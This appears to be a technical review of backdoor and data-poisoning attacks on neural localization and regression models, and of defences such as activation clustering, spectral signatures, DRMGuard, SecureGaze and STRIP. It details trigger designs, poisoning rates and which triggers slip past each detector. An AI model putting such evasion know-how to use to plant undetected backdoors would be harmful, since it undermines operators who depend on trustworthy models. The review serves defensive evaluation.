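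They also added 8,000 correctly priced records around the region to stop the false prices from affecting others nearby. The network then predicted prices 1.4 to 1.6 times the true value for 96.5% of test inputs in the region, compared with 0.4% for an unpoisoned network. Its mean squared error on clean inputs rose by 2.6% and its mean absolute error by 2.8%. Without the surrounding records, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time, but the mean squared error on clean inputs rose by 30%.

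In Li and colleagues' second experiment, on a region with slightly higher volatility, an attack using only the 2,000 false records succeeded 95.2% of the time and left the clean squared error below the unpoisoned network's. Adding 8,000 correct records reduced the success rate to 84.9% and raised the clean squared error to 21% above the unpoisoned level. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that an attacker needs the surrounding records.

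To find the backdoor, the defender compares the network's price Y with the trusted calculation Z. Recalculating every label would expose all the false ones, but Li and colleagues want to avoid that cost. They start from the 10% of training records that the network fits worst and move each input x in small steps that increase the squared difference E = |Y − Z|²:

x_(n+1) = x_n + s_n × ∇E(x_n)

Here s_n is the step size and ∇E is the direction in which the error grows fastest. Each search ends at a local peak of the error. A peak in a region full of training examples is suspicious, but one far from any training data is unsurprising, because networks often make large errors where they have no examples.

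The search found 15,847 distinct peaks. Six had more than 1,000 training records within a distance of 0.1, while no other peak had more than 500. All six were in or next to the poisoned region. Their neighbourhoods contained 3,361 records: 1,823 mislabelled ones, 1,514 correctly labelled ones that the attacker had planted, and 24 clean ones. The defence therefore found 91% of the mislabelled records and wrongly removed very few clean ones.

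The method was much less successful at removing the backdoor. Li and colleagues retrained the network without the flagged records and added the error peaks with their correct prices. The mean squared error in the poisoned region was then 10.95, compared with 21.77 when they retrained with the flagged records still included. The absolute error fell by 39%, from 4.17 to 2.54, although they describe it as about half as large. Both errors are measured from the true price, so they correspond to triggered error in localization.

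The 177 mislabelled records that remained are the likely cause, because they still far outnumbered the clean records in their region. When Li and colleagues gave the corrected peaks more weight in retraining, the squared error in the region fell as low as 1.35, but the clean squared error rose by about a third. They recommend choosing the weight that gives the lowest clean error, but in their results that weight left more of the backdoor in place than any other they tried.

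### What could replace the price calculation?

For localization, the trusted calculation would have to turn a channel measurement into a position without using the suspect data. Simple geometry comes closest to doing this. The strongest path in an ADP has an angle and a delay, which together give a position if the device is in view of the base station and their clocks are synchronized. With the indoor simulation's settings, one delay cell covers 0.6 metres, and 32 antennas separate directions about 3.6 degrees apart, or 0.3 metres at a range of 5 metres. This resolution is enough to expose a label that is wrong by 20 metres, but not by half a metre. If something blocks the direct path, the strongest path is a reflection, and a correct label will look false.

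Ray tracing predicts the channel at a given position, so the operator could calculate the fingerprint for each label and compare it with the recorded one. This would work well on the simulated datasets, because a ray tracer produced them. In a real building, the ray-tracing model would have to include the furniture and the wall materials, and its errors could easily exceed the differences between the fingerprints of neighbouring positions.

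Resurveying some points is the most reliable method and the most expensive. A surveyor visits a record's labelled position and checks whether a measurement taken there matches the record. If 1 record in 101 is poisoned, checking about 300 randomly chosen records gives a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record. Finding one could reveal that someone had tampered with the dataset, but the operator would still have to find the others.

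Distances are also harder to use with the 1,024 cells of an indoor ADP than with five inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that distance becomes worse at separating near points from far ones as the number of dimensions grows. For points scattered at random in a cube, the distances between pairs typically vary by 28% around their average in five dimensions but by only 2% in 1,024. This example exaggerates the problem for localization, because a fingerprint's cells depend mainly on the device's position and so change together. Receiver noise, however, affects each cell separately.

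If this noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of the 1,024 cells, two measurements at the same place are about 45σ apart. A one-cell trigger of 3σ, roughly the size needed to backdoor a flexible network at a poisoning rate of 0.01, increases that distance by only 0.2%. This helps the neighbour check, because the poisoned record stays close to clean records from its true position. But an operator who looks for a separate group of triggered measurements will not find one in the raw data. With so many dimensions, the error search can also easily arrive at a pattern that no real channel would produce, and such a pattern has no true position to compare.

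### Finding poisoned records inside a trained network

Li and colleagues suggest measuring distances between the network's internal values instead, as two well-known methods for classifiers do. Both need a network that has already learned the backdoor, because training amplifies the trigger.

Activation clustering, introduced by Chen and colleagues, has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
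2. Pass every training record through it and save the values in the last hidden layer, called activations.
3. Sort the records by class label.
4. Compress each record's activations to about ten numbers.
5. Split each class into the two groups that fit these numbers best.
6. Test whether either group is poisoned.

Clustering the activations works because the network uses different features to assign clean and poisoned records to the same class. When an attacker adds a sticker to a stop sign and labels it as a speed limit, the network responds to both the stop sign's features and the sticker. On images of handwritten digits with 10% poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

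The fifth step always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the sixth is needed to determine whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues' best test removes a suspicious group, trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the removed records. The new network gives clean records their own label and usually assigns poisoned ones to their original class. A quicker test checks whether one group is unusually small, but clean classes sometimes split 70 to 30.

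Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed the other method, which they describe in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It also trains a network and sorts the records by label. If R(x_i) is the list of internal values for record i and R̄ is the average for its class, the method finds the direction v in which the class varies most and gives each record the score

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose a class has 95 clean records near 0 along this direction and 5 poisoned ones near 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean records score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The operator removes the highest-scoring records, up to one and a half times the number expected to be poisoned, and retrains the network.

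Tran and colleagues tested this on small colour images, with 5,000 clean images per class and 250 or 500 poisoned ones added to the target class. In most cases, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after one pass. In the worst case, where the trigger was a single grey pixel, 57 of 250 remained. These were too few for the network to learn the trigger, and after retraining the attack succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. In the option-pricing study, however, the remaining false records still dominated their region.

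The single pixel resembles the one-cell trigger on an ADP. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* also names the single pixel as a difficult case, reporting that the internal values of clean and poisoned images do not separate well when the trigger is that small. The grey-pixel attack was also one of the weakest that Tran and colleagues tried, succeeding 74% of the time before any screening. Both results suggest that these methods are least reliable against a backdoor that the network has only partly learned.

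Screening has had mixed results against clean-label poisoning. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 100 poisoned images with correct labels. The method flagged 135 images for each pair of classes, but for most pairs none of them was poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested activation clustering against a similar attack on simulated radio signals, and reported reliable detection when the trigger was long enough for the attack to work. However, the researchers had poisoned 40% of the target class, which makes the cluster of poisoned samples much easier to find.

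### From classes to coordinates

Both methods depend on sorting the records by class, which places the poisoned records among honest records with the same label. Coordinates do not provide such classes. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes how this creates a problem for defences in general, because a continuous output has infinitely many possible targets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tunes the spectral signature method for models of program code, still calculates the scores separately for each label.

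An operator could divide the floor into zones and treat each zone as a class. Poisoned records that all have the same target position fall into one zone, where they make up a much larger share of the records than in the whole dataset. The indoor simulation had about 10,000 records per square metre and, at a poisoning rate of 0.01, about 660 poisoned records. If the target were inside the strip, 8% of the records within 0.5 metres of it would be poisoned, and 25% of those within 0.25 metres.

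This concentration matters because spectral signatures need a wider gap between the two groups when poison is rare. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate them if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This guarantee requires a gap of about 24σ at a share of 1% but only 4.9σ at 25%. A smaller gap may also be enough to separate the groups.

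Zones would not help against a constant displacement, which spreads the false labels across the building and leaves about 1% poisoned records in each zone. Activations also vary naturally within a zone, because a position model has to distinguish the points in it, whereas a classifier can treat all speed-limit signs alike. The activations change steadily from one side of the zone to the other, and a pillar that blocks the signal in half of the zone could split clean records into two groups. The operator could reduce the effect of the steady change by estimating how activations vary with position and subtracting that pattern before clustering.

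The retraining test from activation clustering is easier to adapt. The operator removes a suspicious group of records, trains a new model on the rest and checks where that model locates the removed records. Clean records should appear near their labels, and poisoned ones near where the attacker measured them. The operator has to train a new model for each suspicious group.

Spectral signatures also remove records from zones that contain no poison. If 5% of records are expected to be poisoned, the method discards 7.5% of the records in every zone, starting with the most unusual. Those may be the only fingerprints from behind a pillar or inside a doorway, and losing them would increase the clean error there.

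### Adding correctly labelled triggers

An operator who can guess the trigger can also add triggered records with correct labels to the training data. This suits the radar attack, where a metal object is an obvious guess. Bi and colleagues discuss possible defences against their reflector but do not establish how well this one would work.

The squared-error formula gives an idea of how many records the operator would need. Suppose that for every clean record there are p poisoned ones with target position t and q triggered ones with the true position l. A network that recognises the trigger would then output

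(q × l + p × t) / (q + p)

With p = 0.01, a true position of 4 metres and a target of 9 metres, adding one correctly labelled record with the trigger for each poisoned one moves the output back to 6.5 metres, and adding nine moves it to 4.5 metres. A model trained on absolute error would return to 4 metres once these correct records outnumbered the poisoned ones.

The added trigger has to resemble the attacker's closely enough for the network to treat them alike. An operator can walk around with a few metal plates of different sizes, but cannot practically guess a noise pattern spread over 1,024 cells. The correct records also have to cover the places where the attacker might use the trigger, so the operator has to survey the building a second time.

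### When the server cannot see the data

In federated training, the server cannot run any of these checks because it receives weight updates instead of records. *SAFELOC* (2024), by Singampalli, Gufran and Pasricha, addresses this problem for Wi-Fi localization. Its model uses signal strengths from up to 203 access points to choose among reference points 1 metre apart. Each phone estimates its position and retrains its copy of the model on that estimate.

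The attacks that this study calls "backdoor" attacks are ordinary data poisoning, not backdoors as this report uses the term. A malicious phone calculates a separate alteration for each of its fingerprints, designed to increase the model's error, and trains on the altered data. There is no fixed trigger to activate later and no target position, and the study does not report clean error and triggered error separately.

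Its defence has two parts. The first is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a fingerprint and tries to reconstruct it. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.1, the system treats the fingerprint as poisoned and uses the reconstruction instead. Singampalli and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the lowest localization error, but they tested it on the same five buildings and kinds of attack that they used for evaluation, so it may work less well in other buildings or against other attacks.

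The second part operates on the server. It compares each weight in a phone's update, W_LM, with the current shared weight, W_GM, and multiplies the phone's weight by

S = 1 / (1 + |W_LM − W_GM|)

An update that changes a weight from 0.5 to 2.5 keeps a third of its value, while one that changes it to 0.55 keeps 95%. The rule therefore limits large changes but barely affects an attacker who makes small changes to many weights. As published, the next equation adds the scaled weight to the shared one, which would nearly double an unchanged weight in every round. The working system presumably includes an averaging step missing from the equations.

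SAFELOC's mean localization error was 1.33 to 5.9 times lower than that of five other systems under the altered-fingerprint attacks, and 1.2 to 2.11 times lower when the attacker falsified labels. Its worst-case errors were up to 7.8 times lower. One of the five, FEDLOC, has no defence against poisoning and had the highest errors, so the largest improvements are weak evidence of how SAFELOC compares with other defences. Performance remained stable as the number of phones grew from 6 to 24 and the number of malicious ones from 1 to 12.

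The autoencoder might offer little protection against a real trigger. If signal strengths run from 0 to 1, changing one of 203 values adds at most about 0.005 to the mean squared difference, far below the threshold of 0.1. In an ADP with 1,024 cells, a one-cell trigger would have an even smaller effect. The autoencoder also runs on the phones, so an attacker who controls a phone could switch off its autoencoder.

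## Inspecting and repairing a trained model

An operator who downloads a pretrained localization model has no training records to screen, but can still run the model, usually examine its weights, and take trusted measurements at a few surveyed places. Trigger reconstruction needs only these. It searches for a small change that sends many different inputs to the same output. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, and one group has since extended it to models with continuous outputs. That group's two studies used photographs of faces, so the method's value for millimetre-wave localization can only be inferred.

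### Searching one class at a time

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the class-by-class search that some radio triggers reportedly evaded. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, only a large change will make every sign register as a stop sign. If the classifier has a backdoor, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that sends every input to the attacker's class is no larger than the trigger.

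Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces it:

x' = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For a class y_t, the search adjusts the mask and pattern to minimise

loss(y_t, f(x')) + λ × |m|

Here f is the classifier, |m| is the sum of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small triggers. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class y_t.

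The defender then compares the mask sizes for all classes. Suppose five classes need masks of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 16 pixels. The median is 75, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 7.4. The last mask is 59 pixels smaller than the median, so its class has an anomaly index of 59/7.4, or about 8, far above the limit of 2.

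In tests on image classifiers, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for their clean versions. The search does not have to recover the attacker's own trigger. In one face-recognition model, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed one covered about 311 and appeared in a different part of the image.

### Why coordinates defeat this search

A position model has no list of classes to try, but an operator could again divide the floor into zones and test each one. Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for a model that recognises 1,283 people. At that speed, testing every 1-metre zone of the outdoor area that Zhao and colleagues simulated would take about 32 hours. Early stopping reduced the time for the face model by three-quarters, so the time might be acceptable. But both targets in Zhao and colleagues' simulations lay outside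 the surveyed area, so a grid over that area would have missed them.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, which uses the values of neurons inside the network to search for triggers. It can find triggers with no fixed shape, such as a slight warp of the whole image. It relies on a trigger pushing a small group of neurons to nearly the same values whatever else the image contains. In their analysis, Wang, Mei and colleagues count the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor as compromised. FeatureRE looks for a change to the images that keeps such a group nearly constant and makes the network assign the images to a given class. It detected backdoored classifiers with an average accuracy of 93%, but it still has to check every class. It also assumes that a few neurons are enough to decide the output, which is less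 likely to hold when the output is a position.

### Why a position depends on every feature

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score. If a few neurons add 50 points to the attacker's class and the rest of the network can shift the scores by only 10, the classifier always chooses the attacker's class. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked when they kept the top 1% of neurons and set the rest to zero.

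A position model has no such step. Its final layer usually calculates each coordinate j as

y_j = w_j · h + b_j = |w_j| × |h| × cos α_j + b_j

where h is the list of features entering the layer, w_j holds the layer's weights, b_j is a constant, and α_j is the angle between h and w_j. If a few neurons add 50 metres while the others vary by 10, the output still varies by 10 metres. A trigger that produces one fixed position must therefore also suppress or cancel the variation in the other features. The corridor function from earlier does exactly this: one part switches off the normal position and the other supplies the false one.

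*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* measures this effect with the ratio of angle variance (RAV):

RAV = average over all coordinates j of Var(α_j with trigger) / Var(α_j without trigger)

If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees without the trigger and 2 degrees with it, the ratio is 4/100, or 0.04. The measured values were all below 0.1:

| Attack | RAV, gaze direction | RAV, head pose |
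|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch in a corner | 0.0433 | 0.0002 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 0.0489 | 0.0015 |
| Patch on images already labelled near the target | 0.0328 | 0.0803 |
| Slight warp of the whole image | 0.0311 | 0.0003 |

The length of h was less consistent. With the fixed patch, it varied 1.45 times as much on triggered gaze images as on clean ones. The angles in that case were close to 90 degrees, where the cosine is almost zero, so the length hardly affected the output.

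A low ratio follows mostly from the attacker's goal of getting the same output for every triggered image. A network that does this will have nearly constant angles unless changes in length happen to compensate. The ratio is still useful because a search can target it as well as the output.

### How DRMGuard works

DRMGuard, the defence in the same study, never has to guess the target. It looks for a small change that makes the outputs for different images nearly identical, wherever they end up. The search has five steps:

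1. Split the model into its final layer and everything before it, so that the features are available.
2. Train a small generator network that takes a trusted image and returns an altered copy.
3. Adjust the generator to minimise λ₁ × (variance of the outputs) + (average change to the image) + λ₂ × RAV.
4. During this search, restrict changes to the parts of each image that affect the model's output most.
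5. Flag the model if the average change is less than 3% of the largest total pixel value in any trusted image.

The fourth step is meant to prevent false alarms on clean models. A gaze model relies on the eyes, so a small change that spoils the eyes in every photograph makes even a clean model produce similar outputs, and this change could be mistaken for a trigger. DRMGuard uses the model's gradient to calculate a sensitivity T between 0 and 1 for each pixel, then multiplies the generator's change at that pixel by 1 − T. Without this step, it flagged all ten clean models in a test.

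It also flagged all ten when the researchers removed the angle condition, but for a different reason. The search then failed to make the outputs similar and only made the change as small as possible, which put every model below the threshold.

### Tests on gaze and head pose

For each condition, the researchers trained ten clean models and ten backdoored ones. They used 80% of the images for training, gave the defender another 10% as trusted data and kept the last 10% for testing. On MPIIFaceGaze, a dataset of 15 people with 3,000 images each, DRMGuard identified all ten backdoored models for each of the four attacks and wrongly flagged one clean model, for an accuracy of 95% on each attack.

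A clean model does not depend on the attack, so the four results are not independent evidence about false alarms and probably count the same one four times. One false alarm among ten models is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The results varied more between datasets, all tested with the warp attack:

| Dataset | Output | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
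|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze | Gaze | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| ColumbiaGaze | Gaze | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Biwi Kinect | Head pose | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Pandora | Head pose | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 85% |

A shortage of trusted images may explain some of the false alarms on ColumbiaGaze, because a small change that works on a few images is easier to find than one that works on many. The defender had about 590 of ColumbiaGaze's 5,880 images, compared with 4,500 images from MPIIFaceGaze. In a separate test on MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard flagged two clean models when it had 5% of the dataset and none when it had 15%.

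The study compares methods by ROC-AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model needs a smaller change than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers adapted Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE to regression by searching for the target as well as the trigger. Across all four attacks combined, DRMGuard scored 1.000, FeatureRE 0.599 and Neural Cleanse 0.379.

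A score of 1.000 means that every backdoored model needed a smaller change than every clean one. DRMGuard's mistake on MPIIFaceGaze therefore came entirely from its threshold, and a slightly lower one would have given 100%.

The adapted Neural Cleanse scored 0.940 on the warp attack but 0.005 on the patch added to images labelled near the target, where it separated the models almost perfectly but in the wrong order. It has no step to protect sensitive pixels, so it may have found the easy change around the eyes in the clean models. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the problem of infinitely many targets, which the adapted version avoids anyway. FeatureRE's failure fits the theory better. It could not find a change that made the outputs similar, which would be expected if a few neurons cannot determine a continuous output.

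### Repairing the model

DRMGuard repairs a flagged model by applying the reconstructed change to the trusted images, keeping their correct labels, and training the model further on the altered and unaltered images together. The table compares this repair with other methods on a gaze model with the warp backdoor, giving errors in degrees. A good repair raises the attack error and lowers the triggered error.

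| Repair | Attack error | Triggered error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 15.90 |
| DRMGuard | 15.36 | 3.29 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.96 | 4.32 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68 | 16.82 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.92 | 13.13 |

Models with this backdoor had a clean error of about 2.3 degrees, and DRMGuard brought their triggered error to within about a degree of that. But plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the trusted images, achieved 92% of that improvement. Reconstructing the trigger reduced the error by only about one degree more than fine-tuning did. The study tested repairs only on triggered images, so their effect on clean error is unknown.

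Fine-tuning could work less well against a one-cell trigger in an ADP than against the warp. If the cell is almost empty in clean measurements, fine-tuning on clean data barely changes the weights that respond only to that cell. The warp alters the whole image, so the weights behind that backdoor probably also process ordinary images, and fine-tuning changes them.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced a method that removes part of the network and then fine-tunes the rest. On classifiers, it completely disabled most targeted backdoors and cut the success rate of an untargeted attack on traffic signs from 99% to 29%. On the gaze model, the triggered error after fine-pruning was 16.82 degrees, higher than with no repair. This is odd because fine-tuning, the method's last step, reached 4.32 degrees by itself. The group's later study describes its version of fine-pruning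 only as removing neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, so the 16.82 figure probably measures pruning without fine-tuning.

The corridor function shows why pruning alone can fail. Removing the part that supplies 9 metres leaves an output of 0 for every triggered measurement, which is no longer the attacker's target but is still wrong. In the gaze results, too, attack error rose but triggered error did not improve. Adversarial neuron pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021, *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*), which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, did only slightly better.

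### What SecureGaze adds

In *SecureGaze*, the same four researchers (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied essentially the same search to a larger set of gaze models. They trained 200 backdoored and 40 clean models using MPIIFaceGaze and GazeCapture, a dataset of 2.5 million phone-camera images, and added a fifth attack, based on invisible noise. SecureGaze's repair figures for the four earlier attacks on MPIIFaceGaze match DRMGuard's, so the study extends the earlier evidence but does not independently confirm it.

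SecureGaze found 199 of the 200 backdoored models and flagged 5 of the 40 clean ones. Its usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. If 1 in 100 downloaded models has one, about 12 of every 13 flagged models will be clean. This may be tolerable, because an operator could repair every flagged model when the search takes 12 minutes and the repair 100 seconds. The main objection to doing so is that the repair's effect on clean error is unknown.

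Du and colleagues set the threshold by measuring the change needed for ten clean models and taking the value two standard deviations below the average. If the values are normally distributed, about 1 clean model in 44 should fall below the threshold. On the dataset used to set it, 3 of 20 did, which suggests that ten models were too few. For head pose, they raised the threshold from 3% to 5%, and accuracy on Pandora was 100%, up from 85% in the earlier study. They did not repeat the test on ColumbiaGaze, where DRMGuard had done worst.

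The most useful addition is a physical test of a model trained on photographs with a digitally added white square. Four people looked at the corners of a screen while wearing white tape on their faces. With the tape, the attack error was 1.0 to 1.7 degrees. After repair it was 7.6 to 16.6 degrees, close to the 9.8 to 18.9 degrees measured without tape. For each person, however, the repaired model's output was still 0.9 to 2.3 degrees nearer to the target with tape than without, so the backdoor may have kept a small influence.

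Du and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the training and tries to keep the RAV near 1. A weak version of the attack left detection accuracy at 92.5%. A strong version reduced it to 67.5%, which means SecureGaze missed about half of the backdoored models if its false alarms stayed the same. The researchers consider the strong attack ineffective because it didn't steer the gaze estimate accurately, with an attack error of 10.8 degrees. But the trigger still raised the error from about 2.3 degrees to 12.8. In localization, that kind of failure would satisfy an attacker who only wants a device to disappear from its true position.

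No later defence designed for regression models seems to have appeared. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a method for language models, still calculates a score for each of a fixed number of classes. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) deals with a model that the developer can run but not open, such as one a supplier delivers as a finished program. Its search changes a candidate trigger at random and usually keeps the changes that raise a smoothed version of the attack success rate. For a position model, an operator could replace that rate with the variance of the outputs, which can be calculated without access to the weights. But calculating the RAV requires the model's internal features, and DRMGuard did not work without the RAV.

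### Would it work on radio measurements?

None of these defence studies used ADPs or radar heatmaps, but some features of DRMGuard suit radio signals well. Its generator can alter each input differently, which is useful because a transmitted trigger changes with the device's position and the phase of its signal. DRMGuard also does not depend on whether the target lies inside the surveyed area.

The assumption of one fixed output is more limiting. If a backdoor moves every device 4 metres along the corridor, triggered outputs vary as much as clean ones, so a search for identical outputs is unlikely to find it. An operator could instead look for an input change that shifts all outputs by the same amount, by minimising the variance of f(x') − f(x). The operator would also have to set a minimum shift, because leaving the input unchanged gives zero variance. A backdoor that works only in one part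 of a building would be hard to find with either method, unless the operator searched each part separately.

The 3% threshold could catch one of the two triggers in the localization simulations and miss the other. The indoor one-cell trigger of 0.005 is below the limit if the cells of the largest trusted ADP add up to more than 0.17, an average of 0.00016 per cell, which is plausible because natural values start at 0.0001. The strongest noise trigger is about the same size when measured by squares, but its absolute changes add up to about 0.12. It would be below 3% only if the average cell were above about 0.0039, a quarter of the largest natural value, which is unlikely because most cells of an ADP are nearly empty. DRMGuard could therefore reconstruct the noise trigger exactly and still pass the model as clean, unless the search also found a more compact change with the same effect. Du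 and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold may be less effective against large triggers.

An inaccurate localization model could also look backdoored when it is clean. A model that always reports the centre of the room gives identical outputs without any change to the input. The clean indoor network in the simulations was not far from this. Its error implies that its outputs had only about a third of the variance of the true positions, assuming it made the best use of what it had learned.

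The person's reflection in a radar heatmap corresponds to the eyes in a face image. Erasing it would make even a clean model's outputs similar, and it may fill only a few cells. DRMGuard calculates sensitivity separately for each image, so it could protect the reflection wherever the person stands, but nobody has tested this. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ would also need adjusting. Position variance is about 1,600 times larger in the outdoor scene than in the indoor one, so the same λ₁ would balance the search's objectives very differently unless the operator rescaled the coordinates.

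Getting suitable trusted data may be the greatest practical difficulty. Ten per cent of the indoor simulation is about 6,650 measurements, but ten per cent of an ordinary 1,000-point survey is only 100, far fewer than in any of the face experiments. The trusted measurements must also cover the whole site, or the search may find a change that works only in the places where they were taken. If the operator gets them from the same contributors as the original survey, some could be poisoned, and fine-tuning on those would reinforce the backdoor.

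A convincing test would train many clean models from different random starting weights, all clearly better than guessing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of clean models raise a false alarm, about 60 would have to pass without one. Researchers should set the detection threshold using different buildings from those used for testing. The backdoored models should include targets inside the building, constant displacements, and triggers that the researchers physically transmitted or carried past a radar. After each repair, the researchers would need to report clean error, triggered error and attack error, and compare them with the results of plain fine-tuning.

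## Checking signals and positions during use

After deployment, an operator can check each measurement as it arrives and each position before anyone relies on it. These checks may catch a trigger that data screening and model inspection missed. No study seems to have tested them on a backdoored millimetre-wave localization model. The evidence therefore comes from studies of images, simulated control tasks and Wi-Fi, and the geometric examples are calculations.

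### Mixing the input with others

A trigger that works on every input often keeps working when the rest of the input is corrupted. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) use this in *STRIP* to detect triggered images. They blend the incoming image separately with each of N clean images and run the classifier on every blend. When they blended a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the predicted digit changed from blend to blend. When the image of the 8 had a trigger in the corner, the classifier predicted the attacker's class every time.

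The program scores each input by its average entropy:

H = −(1/N) × Σ_n Σ_i y_ni × log₂ y_ni

Here y_ni is the probability that the classifier gives to class i for blend n. The score is 0 if the classifier gives a single class all the probability for every blend, and 1 if it always splits the probability equally between two classes. A low score suggests a trigger. The operator scores some clean images and sets the limit at a value that only 1% of clean images should score below. With this limit and 100 blends per image, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits that had a small square trigger and none of the triggered images in four other tests.

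Other researchers have had worse results with STRIP. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that it caught 63%, 96% and 74% of triggered images on three datasets and missed some faint triggers. That paper promotes a rival method, but the review *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) also describes STRIP as limited to triggers that lie in a corner or barely overlap the main content. Gao, Xu and colleagues did detect a semi-transparent cartoon that covered the whole image, so overlap alone doesn't defeat the method. Some radio triggers also reportedly evade STRIP, as described earlier.

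### The spread of predicted positions

Some localization models do have a list of classes. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Indoor Localization With Channel State Information Tensors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Wi-Fi model that assigns a probability to each surveyed point and reports the probability-weighted average of those points. An operator could apply STRIP to these probabilities without modifying the method.

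A model that outputs coordinates directly has no probabilities, so the natural substitute is the spread of the predicted positions:

S = √((1/N) × Σ_n ‖p_n − p̄‖²)

where p_n is the position for blend n and p̄ is the average of these positions. Suppose a device stands at 2 metres in the 10-metre corridor, and the operator blends its measurement with others from 1, 4, 6 and 9 metres. If the model places each blend halfway between its two sources, it reports 1.5, 3, 4 and 5.5 metres, a spread of about 1.5 metres. With a trigger for 9 metres, it might report 8.9, 9, 9 and 9.1 metres, a spread of 0.07.

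Nobody appears to have tested this on positions. In the closest test, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (*When the World Lies*, 2026) attacked a controller that chooses continuous actions from camera images. They blended each image in equal parts with eight clean ones and measured how closely the resulting actions agreed in direction. This detector separated triggered images from clean ones perfectly when the trigger was a red patch (AUC 1.00), but less well when it was a faint pattern added across the image (AUC 0.72). The patch resembles a one-cell trigger on an ADP and the faint pattern resembles the noise trigger, so the noise trigger may be harder to detect.

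Riaño and colleagues compared the blends inside the network instead, which raised the AUC for the faint pattern to 1.00. But when they trained a new backdoor to make triggered blends look clean, the AUC fell to 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the attack still succeeded in over 96% of triggered episodes.

Blending may disable a trigger. If a trigger raises one cell of an ADP by a fixed amount, and the cell's natural values follow a normal distribution, an equal blend leaves the cell about midway between its clean and triggered levels. A value there is equally common among clean and poisoned records, however large the trigger is. At a poisoning rate of 0.01, a fully flexible network would move its output only 1/101 of the way to the target. Real networks may still respond to a half-strength trigger, as the red-patch result suggests. An operator could give the incoming measurement more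 weight, but the clean outputs would then vary less too.

Like DRMGuard, this check would miss a constant displacement. Gao, Xu and colleagues also concede that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes. Similarly, a localization trigger that works in only one room could evade the check, because blending with measurements from other rooms may disable the trigger.

### Why mixed radio measurements may be unrealistic

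A blend of two ADPs contains two direct paths, each at half strength, and two sets of reflections. A single device has at most one direct path, and its position and the walls determine its reflections. The blend is therefore unlike anything in the training data. A clean model might place all such inputs near the same point, such as the middle of the room, and the small spread in predicted positions would cause a false alarm.

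The result also depends on whether the operator mixes the signals before or after computing the ADPs. If a cell has a value of 0.01 in both ADPs, their average is 0.01. If the operator averages the channel matrices first, the cell can have any value from 0 to 0.01, depending on the phases. Averaging the matrices at least has a physical meaning, because their sum is what a base station would measure if two devices sent the same symbols at once. Similarly, mixing two raw radar recordings imitates a room with two people, although a model trained on one person at a time may still fail on the mixture.

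Milder disturbances, such as adding realistic receiver noise or leaving out a few antennas, would avoid this problem. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* replaces the blending with one small calculated pattern that disturbs clean predictions but barely affects the trigger, and reports detecting more than 99.6% of triggered images on each dataset. A localization version would need a pattern that shifts the position estimates for most clean signals, so that a backdoor that holds its output fixed would be noticeable.

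### Comparing the output with geometry

A geometric check needs no mixing. In the earlier radar example, a return at a range of 5 metres and an angle of 30 degrees implied a position of (2.5, 4.33). If the model reports (0.5, 1.0), the two disagree by

√((2.5 − 0.5)² + (4.33 − 1.0)²) ≈ 3.9 metres

If the normal error is 0.3 metres, an operator might flag any output more than 0.9 metres from the geometric estimate. This check would miss false positions within that distance. It could also miss an attack triggered by a spoofed echo, if the echo is strong enough to move the geometric estimate towards the attacker's target position as well.

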